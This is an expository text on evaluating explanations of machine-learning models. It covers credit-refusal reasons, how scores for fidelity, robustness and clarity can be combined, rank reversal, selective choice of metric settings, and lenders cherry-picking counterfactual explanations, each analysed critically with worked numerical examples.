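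On the scorecard, people who just passed have 30 points for their payment record, only 5 more than the refused applicant, so a weak payment record is not the main difference between them. Comparing the applicant with all applicants would still rank payment record first. The comparison with people who just passed shows one way to qualify, but there are others, because the scorecard adds up points and a gain of 30 on any factor would be enough.

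A very strong reference profile can make most of the explanation irrelevant to the refusal. The reference in the Wells Fargo example takes the 75th percentile of each predictor and has a default risk of only 1.6%, compared with the cut-off of 25%. Another refused applicant had a risk of 29.4%, just above the cut-off. In log-odds, this applicant is at −0.88, the cut-off at −1.10 and the reference at −4.12. The procedure divides the full difference of 3.24 between applicant and reference among the predictors, although a reduction of 0.22 would have been enough for approval. About 93% of the difference lies between the cut-off and the reference. Credit age accounts for 59.5% of the full difference and the number of recent credit inquiries for 31.2%, but these shares need not hold for the 0.22 that decided the outcome.

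Nair and colleagues say their method works with any reference, and they discuss using the point on the approval line closest to the applicant, which would show the smallest changes that lead to approval. They see two difficulties with this. The line's position is estimated from data, and each applicant would have a different reference, which may be hard to explain to customers. They also suggest finding the closest point while changing only the factors that an applicant can change more easily.

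Even if the bank uses a reference near the approval cutoff, it has to choose among many different profiles that only just qualify. It could average the shares over several of them, as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* describes, but it would still have to choose the profiles and their weights. The paper also points out that the shares always add up to the difference in scores, so this is no evidence that the reference was appropriate.

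### Factors that count only together

It is harder to justify a way of dividing a joint effect. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilization raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4 only when they occur together. Delinquency (late payment) and credit inquiries independently raise the log-odds by 3 and 2.5, respectively. The Shapley formula gives each of the two interacting factors ½ × (4 − 0) + ½ × (0 − 0) = 2.

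| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries, yet correcting either factor it omits would lower the log-odds more than correcting either one it lists. If the applicant is 3.5 above the approval line, correcting the utilization alone would lead to approval, but correcting the delinquency or the inquiries alone would not. If the high utilization was a reporting error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

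The bank could instead rank factors by how much the log-odds fall when it corrects each one alone. The notice would then name credit history and utilization. But correcting both lowers the log-odds by only 4, because the first correction removes their whole joint effect. Correcting delinquency and inquiries lowers them by 5.5. Correcting delinquency and either credit history or utilization lowers them the most, by 7, but neither ranking selects such a pair.

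Shanklin and colleagues also give a counter-case, in which a penalty applies if *either* of two factors is adverse. If the penalty is again 4, the two cases compare as follows:

| | Penalty needs both factors | Penalty needs either factor |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley share of each factor | 2 | 2 |
| Fall if the applicant corrects one factor | 4 | 0 |
| Fall if the applicant corrects both | 4 | 4 |

In the counter-case, where the applicant has to correct both factors, ranking by single corrections would give each factor a value of zero, so the notice might omit a penalty that helped cause the refusal. The Shapley shares give each factor some credit, but they are the same in both cases, even though the other applicant needs to correct only one factor.

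The three grounds don't settle which ranking to use. Dividing the joint effect has the explanatory advantage that nothing is counted twice. In the first case the Shapley shares add up to 9.5, the whole difference, while the falls from single corrections add up to 13.5. The institutional rules require the lender to disclose its principal reasons but don't specify how a joint effect should influence their order. The educational purpose is a reason to name whatever the applicant could most usefully correct, but the counter-case shows that single corrections don't reliably identify it. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender who uses the Shapley ranking must still explain why shares of responsibility should decide what the notice discloses, and how this helps the applicant.

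The problem arises partly because the notice gives only two reasons. If it gave four, which is still within the number that the official interpretation considers likely to help, it would name every factor. For a model with many more factors, a notice with four reasons could still leave out an important pair. A bank could also treat credit history and utilization as one factor with a share of 4, which would put the pair first. The notice would then need to say that the two count only together and that correcting either one is enough. The rules don't require this explanation, but without it an applicant could not tell the two cases apart.

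A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 offers some protection against errors that a notice fails to mention. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and give them a way to correct inaccuracies. The applicant in the example could then find the wrong utilization figure. But a complete list of the data does not show which entries mattered, so it does not replace the reasons.

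Lenders can also judge notices by standards other than the Shapley ranking. Shanklin and colleagues note that in 2023 FinRegLab, a US research organisation, tested tools for generating notices with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, and assessed the reasons by different criteria.

### The European right to an explanation

European law puts more emphasis on whether the person can understand the explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice held that this right entitled the customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a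 complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, but telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result could be.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a related right when certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, contribute to a decision that significantly affects them. They can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

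### How much fidelity a lender may give up for clarity

Both the US rules and the European court let a lender make an explanation clearer by leaving out detail, but not by saying something false. Under the US rules, a notice may omit minor factors, the size of each contribution and even its direction. It may not omit a principal reason, or replace an obscure factor with a more familiar one that the model did not use. The European court does not require the formula, and a formula alone is not enough. The explanation must describe what the lender actually did with the data.

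The systems differ in what a short explanation can leave out. In the first interaction example, a lender could tell an applicant who is 3.5 above the line that lower utilization would have led to approval. This is brief, true and more useful for correcting the record than the notice that lists delinquency and inquiries. But it omits delinquency, which may be a principal reason under the US rules. It would also do little to expose discrimination, since a lender could mention a harmless change that would have led to approval and omit a protected characteristic that also counted.

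A notice is allowed to leave out a factor's direction, but it can then mislead even when it names the right factor. A reader who sees "number of late payments" will assume that more late payments mean higher risk, and the model may lower the risk for some people who have more of them. Nair and colleagues therefore argue that a credit model should match such expectations. They trained one whose predicted risk could only rise with late payments and inquiries and only fall with credit age. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, was 0.797 on test data, compared with 0.787 for an unconstrained network. The constraint made the reasons clearer without making them less faithful, and it did not reduce accuracy on this one simulated dataset. But it covered only six of the ten predictors. Balances could still push the risk either way, so a notice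 that gave "total balance" as a reason would need to say whether the balance was too high or too low.

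## Can the scores be combined into one ranking?

Suppose a developer has three metrics that have passed their checks, one each for fidelity, robustness and clarity. Each runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The developer scores three explanation methods:

| Method | Fidelity | Robustness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Each method is best on one property, so the developer needs a rule for choosing. The common rules give different answers:

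| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Average score | C (0.70, against 0.67 for B and 0.57 for A) |
| Average rank | C (1.67, against 2.17 for A and B) |
| Weighted sum, 0.7 on fidelity and 0.15 on each other property | A (0.75) |
| Weighted sum, 0.7 on clarity and 0.15 on each other property | B (0.795) |
| Fidelity of at least 0.65, then the clearest | C |
| Strict priority, with fidelity first | A |
| Pareto set | A, B and C |

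### What each rule assumes

An average treats 0.1 of fidelity as worth the same as 0.1 of clarity. A weighted sum changes that ratio. With weights of 0.7 for fidelity and 0.15 for clarity, a method has to gain 0.47 in clarity to make up for losing 0.1 in fidelity. Both rules require that a difference of a given size mean the same thing anywhere on the scale. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) rates methods from 1 to 5 on parts of faithfulness, robustness and complexity. For stability, decision trees get 1 and RuleFit, which combines several trees, gets 3. Averaging such ratings would assume that the step from 1 to 3 is worth as much as the step from 3 to 5, which a five-point rating doesn't guarantee.

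An average rank needs only the order of the methods on each metric, but it ignores how far apart their scores are. It would be the same if A's fidelity were 0.71 instead of 0.9.

Wang and Rangaiah (2025), in *Multi-Criteria Decision-Making*, point out that a weighted sum lets a high score on one criterion fully offset a low score on another. They also describe a weighted product, which raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. In the product, a low score lowers the total more, and a score of zero rules a method out. If robustness and clarity share the remaining weight equally, A ranks first in the weighted sum once fidelity's weight passes 0.60. In the weighted product, fidelity's weight must pass 0.69 because A's clarity score is low.

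A minimum fidelity score prevents this kind of compensation below that score. B's fidelity of 0.6 excludes it, however clear it is. Fidelity above the minimum is ignored, so A's 0.9 gives it no advantage over C's 0.7. The result depends on the minimum chosen. The developer would choose B with a minimum of 0.60 and A with a minimum of 0.75, and therefore needs a reason for the number, such as the harm a wrong explanation would do.

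Strict priority uses the second property only to break exact ties on the first, so a method with a fidelity of 0.701 ranks above one with 0.700 even if the latter is far clearer. Counting small differences as ties would let clarity decide such cases, but it can leave no winner. Suppose fidelity scores within 0.2 of each other count as tied, and clarity breaks the ties. Then A can beat B on fidelity, B can tie with C on fidelity and beat it on clarity, and C can tie with A on fidelity and beat it on clarity. Setting a minimum score avoids such cycles because it compares each method with a fixed threshold.

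One method beats another if it is at least as good on every property and better on at least one. The Pareto set contains every method that no other method beats, and finding it requires no common scale or weights. A method with scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4 would be excluded because C is better on all three properties. The set narrows the options but does not rank the methods that remain. Belonging to it is weak evidence of quality, because a method with the highest clarity score belongs even if its fidelity is close to zero.

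A weighted sum can also miss a good compromise in the Pareto set. Suppose a fourth method scores 0.72, 0.5 and 0.55. No other method matches or beats it on all three scores, but the averages of A's and B's scores are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.6. Whatever the weights, A or B must have a weighted sum at least as high as that of these averages, so the fourth method can never rank first on its own. It would be chosen by requiring a fidelity of at least 0.65 and then picking the method with the highest clarity.

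### How far the weights can move

C wins with equal weights, but only narrowly. The table shows what happens when one weight changes and the other two properties share the rest equally:

| Weight that changes | Choice |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | C below 0.60 (tied with B at 0), A above |
| Robustness | B below 0.27, C above |
| Clarity | C below 0.38, B above |

Raising clarity's weight from 0.33 to 0.39 would put B first, and few developers could justify choosing 0.33 over 0.39. Fidelity's weight would have to nearly double for A to rank first.

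Over all the possible weights that add up to 1, C wins for 48% of them, B for 38% and A for 14%. If fidelity must have at least half the weight, the shares change to 57% for A, 28% for C and 15% for B. Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues (2018), in *On Obtaining Stable Rankings*, use the share of weights that produce a ranking as a measure of its stability, and they let the user limit the calculation to acceptable weights. (They measure the share by angle, which would give slightly different percentages here.)

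Asudeh and colleagues give the example of ranking computer science departments by measured and predicted citations, with one parameter to balance the two. As the parameter goes from 0 to 1, the top 100 departments appear in 336 different orders. Cornell is 11th when the parameter is 0.3. It is 10th in the most stable order, but that order covers only 2% of the weights. They add that when an order covers a very small share of the weights, this may suggest that someone chose the weights to get a particular result.

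Holding under a large share of the weights doesn't show that a ranking is right. Chen and Jagadish (2026) say in *The General Stability of Ranking* that stability measures robustness and does not determine which ranking is best. An auditor who needs to find every use of a forbidden feature would reject most of the weights under which C wins, so C's larger share is no reason for the auditor to prefer it.

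Sometimes the weights hardly matter. *ExplainReduce* (2025) summarises a whole model by selecting a few explanations of individual predictions, using a weighted sum of how many cases they cover and how faithful they are. In its tests, the results were not overly sensitive to the weight, so 0.5 is a harmless choice there. A developer can only find out whether the weights matter by trying different ones.

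### Adding a method that nobody would choose

Explanation metrics don't all run from 0 to 1. Infidelity, for example, has no upper limit. Developers therefore often rescale each metric so that the worst method compared gets 0 and the best gets 1 (min–max scaling). A method's rescaled score then depends on which other methods are in the comparison.

Suppose the weights are 0.4 for fidelity and 0.3 for each of the others, and the developer adds a method D with scores of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. D is no better than A, B or C on any property.

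| Method | Combined score without D | Combined score with D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| D | – | 0 |

Adding D makes A the winner, although the original scores of A, B and C have not changed. Before D was added, A and B had the worst robustness, so scaling turned their 0.5 into 0. Now D has the worst, and their 0.5 stays at 0.5. Without rescaling, C wins with or without D, scoring 0.70 against 0.66 for B and 0.60 for A.

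Average ranks have the same weakness. Suppose the developer adds two methods slightly worse than A, one scoring 0.85, 0.4 and 0.2 and the other 0.80, 0.4 and 0.2. C then drops from second to fourth place on fidelity, and its average rank worsens from 1.67 to 2.33. A's average rank stays at 2.17, so A now ranks first. A benchmark that includes several variants of one method can therefore favour the best of those variants.

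Decision theorists call this *rank reversal*. Cabral, Giarda and colleagues (2025), in *Closing a 17-Year Gap*, list five types:

- The order changes when someone adds or removes an irrelevant option.
- The best option changes when a worse option replaces one of the losers.
- Adding or removing an irrelevant option produces a circle, in which each option beats the next and the last beats the first.
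- Rankings of smaller groups of options conflict with the overall ranking.
- The order changes when someone removes a criterion on which all the options are equal.

They tested 27 combinations of ranking procedure and dataset, reproduced from 20 published methods. When they made the losing options somewhat worse, the winner stayed the same in 96.3% of cases. Comparing the options two at a time produced violations of transitivity, such as circles, in 14.8%. Rankings rebuilt from smaller comparisons were inconsistent with the original in 48.1%. The first test usually worsened an option by no more than its distance from the next one down, so it provides little evidence about the effect of adding an outlier such as D.

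Reversals of the first two types can't happen if a rule computes each method's result from that method's own scores, with the weights, scales and cut-offs fixed in advance. Adding or removing a method then doesn't change the order of the others. A weighted sum on fixed scales meets this condition, as does a rule that drops methods below a fixed minimum on one property and then picks the best on another. Average ranks and min–max scaling do not. A developer can fix a scale by setting 0 at the score of a random explanation and 1 at a score good enough for the intended use.

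Cabral and colleagues describe the view that reversals are not a fault, because there is no true ranking to discover and instability reflects how loosely the data determine an order. That may be true of B and C, whose scores are close. But this view does not justify the reversal that D causes, which comes from the arithmetic and not from the developer's values.

### Counting metrics is a weighting

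An average over all available metrics looks neutral, but the number of metrics for each property acts as a weight. Suppose a developer uses five fidelity metrics and one clarity metric, and the five all give the fidelity scores in the example:

| Method | Average of all six metrics | Average of the two properties |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.67 | 0.60 |

Fidelity has five-sixths of the weight in the first column and half in the second, which is why the choice changes from A to B. The five-to-one ratio may reflect only how many metrics of each kind a software library offers. Averaging all 20 metrics in the LATEC benchmark would give fidelity 55% of the weight, robustness 30% and clarity 15%.

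Two metrics can also be near copies of each other. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices* (Dehghani, Thakker and colleagues, 2026) compares heat maps for a skin-lesion classifier designed for a small, low-power chip. Its fidelity score averages three rescaled metrics: insertion, deletion and the area over the perturbation curve. Deletion averages the model's score as patches are removed, and the area over the perturbation curve averages the drop from the original score. Every method starts from the same images and the same model, so these two metrics are nearly identical after rescaling. The fidelity score therefore gives two-thirds of its weight to removing patches and one-third to restoring them.

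The spread of the scores also affects the combined ranking. If every method scores between 0.94 and 0.96 on a metric, that metric barely changes how the methods rank on an average of the raw scores. Min–max scaling stretches those differences over the full range from 0 to 1, even if they are only noise. On the scanned documents in DocXEval, where most methods were statistically indistinguishable on sparseness, this would turn near-ties into large gaps.

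### Software that recommends a method

Cugny, Aligon and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Choose You?*, built a tool called AutoXAI that automates a weighted sum. The user chooses a question, a type of explanation and a weight for each property. The tool picks suitable methods and metrics, then searches for the settings of each method that give the best combined score:

combined score = (1 / number of metrics) × Σ weight × rescaled metric score

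In one demonstration, the tool explained a neural network that predicted the progression of diabetes from ten features of 442 patients. The weights were 1 for robustness, 2 for fidelity and 0.5 for having few features. The best settings it reported for LIME were:

| Features shown | Robustness | Fidelity | Brevity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.727 | 0.833 | 1.351 | 1.023 |
| 3 | 0.703 | 0.991 | 0.745 | 1.019 |
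| 5 | 0.682 | 1.068 | 0.139 | 0.963 |

The single-feature explanation comes first by 0.004. Lowering the weight on brevity from 0.5 to below about 0.48 puts the three-feature explanation first, and lowering it below about 0.22 puts the five-feature explanation first. A new search with those weights might also find other settings. But no choice of positive weights would put Kernel SHAP ahead of LIME, because for each number of features in the published results, LIME was better on robustness and fidelity and equal on brevity.

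The combined score therefore distinguishes clearly between methods but barely between explanation lengths, which a user couldn't tell from the ranking alone. Cugny and colleagues suggest that the physician instead look at explanations of different sizes and decide how many features are needed. AutoXAI's scaling uses earlier results from the search, so its scores also depend on which settings it has already tried.

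Dehghani and colleagues start with a Pareto set instead. They scored heat maps on fidelity, stability and the estimated cost of running them, and discarded every setting that was worse than another on at least one measure and better on none. They then ranked the rest with weights for different users. The clinical weights are 0.45 for fidelity, 0.40 for stability and 0.15 for cost. But a further rule selects the clinical setting with the highest fidelity and breaks ties by cost, then stability, so the weights don't affect which heat map the hospital gets. Stability comes last in this strict order of priority, despite its weight of 0.40. They proposed a review by medical experts but have not yet carried it out.

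A Pareto comparison also depends on which methods are included. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares methods by accuracy and running time, and finds its own method in the Pareto set in four of six cases. To keep the charts readable, it leaves out SamplingSHAP, which took over three hours on each of two models while the other methods took less than 20 minutes. A very slow method still belongs in the set if it is the most accurate, so a reader who can wait three hours may be missing an option.

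### Combining the explanations themselves

A developer can merge the explanations from several methods instead of choosing one method. Bhatt and colleagues consider taking the mean or median of each feature's attributions, or finding the feature ranking that disagrees least with the rankings from the separate methods. They prove that the mean explanation's error is no larger than the average error of the explanations it combines. This guarantee is modest, because if one method is right and two are wrong in the same way, the mean is worse than the correct one.

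A merged explanation can also lose a property that all its parts had. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of two explanations, (−1, 0) and (0, 1), that each give weight to only one of two features. Each has a complexity of 0, but their mean, (−0.5, 0.5), has the highest complexity possible for two features. One of their proposed remedies is to search between the explanations for a simpler combination. For an image of a handwritten digit, this lowered complexity to 3.208, from 3.688 for the least complex of the original methods.

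One method for improving robustness averages the SHAP explanations of the most similar past cases, giving closer cases more weight. On hospital data, it lowered average sensitivity from 0.47 to 0.31 but raised complexity from 2.33 to 2.61. The researchers compared it with SHAP on sensitivity and complexity but not on fidelity, the property most at risk when one patient's explanation comes from other patients. They considered one criterion at a time and left improving several together to later work.

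Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, take up that problem. For each prediction, they score the explanations from LIME, SHAP and a rule-based method called Anchor on complexity, stability and faithfulness. They then turn the scores into a weight for each method, for example with a procedure called TOPSIS:

weight = distance from worst / (distance from best + distance from worst)

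The "best" and "worst" methods are imaginary. On each metric, they have the best or worst score of any method compared. A final rule uses the weights to merge the three rankings of features into one. Chatterjee and colleagues weighted the three criteria equally because they saw too little information or consensus to justify unequal weights.

The final rule made a large difference. On a set of German loan applications, merging by weighted sum gave an explanation with the best average rank for complexity, 1.4 out of 4. Merging by Condorcet's method, which compares features two at a time, gave one with an average rank of 4.0, the worst possible. Switching from weighted sum to Condorcet's method moved the merged explanation from first or second place to last in all five datasets, though each comparison used only five cases.

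The complexity metric may be partly responsible. It uses only the ranks of the features, and its formula gives every ranking without ties the same value. Scores can therefore differ only because of ties, and the two merging rules may produce different numbers of ties.

### When a single ranking helps

A combined score is useful for sorting many similar options, such as hundreds of settings for one method, when no one could examine each by hand and a slightly wrong choice does little harm. It is also safe when the same method scores higher under every weighting that the people involved would accept, as LIME did against SHAP for diabetes, because their disagreement about the weights doesn't change which method comes first.

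A suits a compliance audit and B could suit a music recommendation, but averaging the scores ranks C first for both. A single ranking like this presents a judgement about whose errors matter as if it were a measurement, and readers can't see that raising clarity's weight by 0.06 would change the result.

When errors are serious, a minimum for fidelity is easier to defend than a weight. A hospital can discuss with its doctors how often an explanation may mislead them, but it would struggle to say how much extra clarity would make up for losing 0.1 of fidelity. It can then show the Pareto set of the methods that meet the minimum, with their scores listed separately. If two methods remain and each is better on something that matters, it is better to let the people who will rely on the explanations choose than to use a formula.

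## What goes wrong when the choice is arbitrary, and what helps?

A developer can choose badly between conflicting metrics by copying earlier papers, by waiting to see which metric favours a preferred method, or by picking whichever metric protects the organisation that made the decision. All three can produce the same published table of scores, but they harm different people and can be noticed in different ways.

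### Choosing by habit

A fidelity test that removes parts of an input has several settings, such as how many pixels to remove at a time and what to replace them with. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) note in *From Flexibility to Manipulation* that researchers usually take these settings from similar studies. Researchers have no correct explanation to tune the settings against, and trying every combination takes too long, so a study commonly uses only one way of replacing pixels.

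The simplest example compares three methods on images of handwritten digits. One method, saliency, scores each pixel by the gradient. The test is a form of deletion that measures the area under the model's score curve, so a lower value is better.

| Method | Score with random noise as the replacement | Score with blurring as the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |
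| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |

LRP ranks last with noise and first with blurring. Both replacements are common, so a team that chose noise to match an earlier paper would recommend saliency without knowing that the result depended on that choice.

Habit can also determine which property a study measures. Researchers often judge networks trained to give better heat maps by how well the maps match regions that people have marked. Akter and colleagues trained a brain-scan network to give consistent heat maps, and the share of the heat map inside the tumour rose from 11.17% to 18.01%. This is a clear improvement in the match with the tumour, but that match doesn't measure consistency, and the fidelity metrics showed no consistent gain. Akter and colleagues recommend measuring the targeted property directly, but concede that they only looked at examples of it.

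This failure harms the people who later rely on the explanations, such as a radiologist whose hospital picked the wrong method, even though nobody meant to mislead them. If a study's only reason for using a metric is that earlier papers used it, the choice may be habit. Repeating the test with another common setting is an easy way to find out whether the choice mattered.

### Choosing after seeing the scores

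A developer who knows that the settings matter can try several and publish the one that favours a preferred method. Suppose three methods are equally good and each setting ranks one of them first at random. If the developer tries five settings, the chance that at least one ranks the preferred method first is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%. Real settings resemble each other, so the true chance is lower, but it can still be high.

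Wickstrøm and colleagues tested how far someone could move a result on purpose while using only settings that are common in the literature. They allowed three sizes for the group of pixels removed at each step, three replacements, and attributions with or without normalisation, which makes 18 combinations. For each of the three methods, they searched for a combination that favoured it over the other two. The table shows which method came first:

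| Images | Usual settings | Settings chosen for LRP | Settings chosen for saliency | Settings chosen for Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Saliency | LRP | Saliency | Saliency |
| Clothing | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |
| Chest X-rays | LRP | LRP | Saliency | Kernel SHAP |
| ImageNet photographs | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |

On the chest X-rays, any of the three methods could come first, depending on the settings. Under the settings chosen for saliency or for Kernel SHAP, that method beat the other by only about 0.4, which may be a tie, but both beat LRP by more than 6, so LRP went from first place to a clear last. On ImageNet, saliency stayed first, but its lead over Kernel SHAP shrank from 3.79 to 0.45.

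Wickstrøm and colleagues also tuned the settings for one method at a time, which lowered its score by 66 to 82%. Part of this drop probably comes from the number of steps used to compute the score. The small images have 784 pixels, so removing 28 at a time takes 28 steps and removing 56 takes 14. The published areas seem to be sums of the model's score over the steps, not averages, because some exceed 28, the most that 28 steps could give if the score is a probability. Halving the number of steps would then roughly halve the area for any explanation. The changes in order are therefore better evidence of manipulation than the lower scores, and scores from different settings shouldn't be compared.

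An analyst can make the same kind of selection among models. *X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) shows how to search many models of similar accuracy for one whose explanation supports a conclusion chosen in advance. The name comes from p-hacking, in which researchers repeat a statistical analysis in different ways until one gives a significant result. For the features that were open to this, a guided search found such models three times as fast as random sampling, on average. Datasets are more vulnerable the more their features duplicate each other's information, because equally good models can then rank those features differently.

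Selective reporting harms developers who adopt the winning method and researchers whose better method lost. It is hard to detect from a published table, which looks the same whether researchers chose the settings out of habit or to favor a method. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, note that manipulation of explanation metrics can be unintentional. Reviewers can ask for every setting the researchers tried and compare the published settings with a plan written before the test. They can also ask why settings differ from those in the same group's earlier papers if no reason is given.

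### Ranking across settings

The remedy that Wickstrøm and colleagues propose is to rank the methods under every reasonable setting and average the ranks:

mean resilience rank = average over all settings of (rank / number of methods)

The best method in a setting has rank 0, so lower is better. In the handwritten digits example, saliency ranks 0 with noise and 1 with blurring, for an average of 0.17. LRP ranks 2 and 0, for an average of 0.33, and Kernel SHAP ranks 1 and 2, for an average of 0.50. Because the ranks are averaged, a developer can no longer move LRP to first place by switching to blurring.

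Across all settings and all four datasets, LRP averages 0.29 (standard deviation 0.14), Kernel SHAP 0.31 (0.31) and saliency 0.41 (0.30). Given these standard deviations, LRP and Kernel SHAP are practically tied.

These averages also suggest that rankings can move further than the deliberate search showed. Saliency came first in every clothing and ImageNet column of the table above, but it has the worst average rank on both datasets. Unless one set of published figures contains an error, other methods must have beaten it under many settings that the search did not select.

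The average reduces the room for selection but doesn't eliminate it, because someone still has to decide which settings are reasonable. Wickstrøm and colleagues warn that a bad decision could make manipulation easier. The ranks also depend on which methods the researcher includes, and the computation required rises quickly with the number of methods and settings. Some settings also change what the test measures. If an auditor needs to know what happens when income is replaced with the mean income, results for an income of zero don't belong in the average.

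### Protecting the provider

Explanations carry a different risk when the giver and recipient have opposing interests. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, contrast these situations with cooperative ones, such as debugging or scientific research, where everyone wants the most informative explanation. A bank that refuses a loan knows the applicant may use the explanation to contest the decision, so it has no incentive to choose a revealing one.

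The bank can influence the explanation through the explanation method and its settings, the model, and the reference data that some methods compare the applicant with. Bordt and colleagues show how much freedom this gives:

- On a German credit dataset with 20 features, each person had more than 100 *counterfactual explanations*, which name changes that would have reversed the decision.
- On a diabetes dataset, two kinds of model agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP explained them differently for a case on which they agreed.
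- In an artificial example with two population groups, comparing a person with everyone instead of only their own group moved almost all the attribution from one feature to the other.

The bank can therefore mislead an applicant without saying anything false. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) distinguishes providers who alter the model or its data to get a convenient explanation from those who only pick a convenient one from the explanations available. The second group leaves the model unchanged, so checking it for tampering would not detect this.

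Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, describe Alice, whose loan application was refused. The lender told her she would have been accepted with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This was true, and she got the loan two years later. But changing only her gender to male would also have reversed the decision, and the lender had said it preferred explanations that change fewer features. *Explanation Hacking* (2024) argues that explanations should aim for understanding rather than feasible steps towards a better result. Alice's case supports this, because the advice worked but hid the discrimination.

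A lender can also choose its stated preference after seeing the options. In another example from Hinns and colleagues, a woman of 30 with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 could have received either of these explanations:

| Changes that would lead to approval | Features changed | Distance after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €28,000, male | 2 | 1.044 |
| Income of €26,000, permanent job, age 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

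The first explanation is better if the lender counts features, and the second is better if it measures distance. A lender that wants to hide the role of gender can look at both, choose the second, and say that it measures distance. This looks reasonable because distance is a standard criterion.

Hinns and colleagues tested whether an auditor would notice a hidden preference by simulating a provider that claimed to change as few features as possible but secretly avoided changes to sex, relationship and marital status. All of the first 10 explanations were consistent with the claim, but eight of the first 100 were not. If 8% of cases reveal the preference, a random sample of 10 has a 43% chance of including none of them, and an auditor needs 36 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

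This auditor could rerun the whole procedure. The usual quality scores are little help to an auditor who can't, because random variation can hide the selection. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair had the same random starting points, but only one could change sensitive features. In 25 pairs, the run that avoided sensitive features changed fewer features on average. Even a successful rerun shows only that the stated procedure can produce the explanation, because the provider may have tried other procedures without disclosing them.

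Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can put test cases to the model should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly. This is good advice for detecting discrimination, since a single query changing only the gender in Alice's application would have exposed the problem. But Alice can't query the bank's model, and a test of the whole system doesn't show her why the bank refused her. Explanations are also often legally required, as they are for US lenders.

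Bordt and colleagues also argue that nobody can say which of two plausible explanations is more correct. This holds only until someone specifies what the explanation has to state. If a rule required lenders to give the explanation with the fewest changes, Alice's explanation would break it. Hinns and colleagues therefore want regulators to agree on fixed procedures for each field, with the random starting points set in advance. Bordt and colleagues say that a society that won't allow the provider any discretion has to forbid complex models for such decisions and require simpler ones, such as models people can read directly. They add that they know of no research on whether those models resist manipulation when interests conflict.

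### The XAI Evaluation Card

Better documentation can also limit arbitrary choices. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes a form that researchers would complete whenever they introduce an explanation metric. Gipiškis and Kurasova reviewed eleven surveys and found that papers often don't specify which property a metric measures or where its results are valid, and rarely discuss disagreements with other metrics.

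They fill in the card for the deletion score:

| Part of the card | Fields | Entries for the deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name; target properties; whether the evaluation involves people | Fidelity; no people involved |
| Scope and context | Models and data; assumptions | Heat maps and text attributions; assumes that the replacement value is meaningful |
| Implementation and validation | Code; validation evidence; gaming risk; known failure cases | Highly sensitive to the replacement value; misleading when features are correlated |
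| Relationships and limitations | Related metrics; disagreement handling; limitations | May conflict with insertion; researchers should not use it alone |

The gaming-risk field describes how a method could score well without being better on the target property. For example, a method could score well on deletion by picking pixels whose removal lowers the model's confidence only because the image looks unnatural.

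The disagreement field states which property takes priority in the intended deployment, and why. Gipiškis and Kurasova put deletion ahead of insertion when a deployment strictly requires finding the features that the model needs, as in a safety audit. The A, B, C model from earlier, in which A and B are redundant, shows what this means. Two explanations that rank the features differently get these average scores over the four stages of removal or restoration:

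| Order of importance | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| A, C, B | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Deletion favours the order that puts A and B next to each other, because the score drops sharply only after both are gone. Insertion favours A followed by C, because that order builds up the full score fastest. If B is a forbidden feature that duplicates A, an auditor would want it near the top of the list, so it makes sense to prefer deletion here, as the card recommends. But removing A alone still leaves the score unchanged, which is the failure with correlated features noted on the card.

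### What the card leaves open

The completed example shows that the form lacks a field for whether a high or a low score is better. For deletion, a low score is better. Yet the gaming-risk entry describes how a method could get a "high" score by making the model's confidence fall, and according to the entry on correlated features, such features can make the score "artificially low". Both entries have the direction reversed, because a faster fall in confidence lowers the raw score and a redundant feature that keeps confidence up raises it. A reader who took these entries literally would rank the methods backwards.

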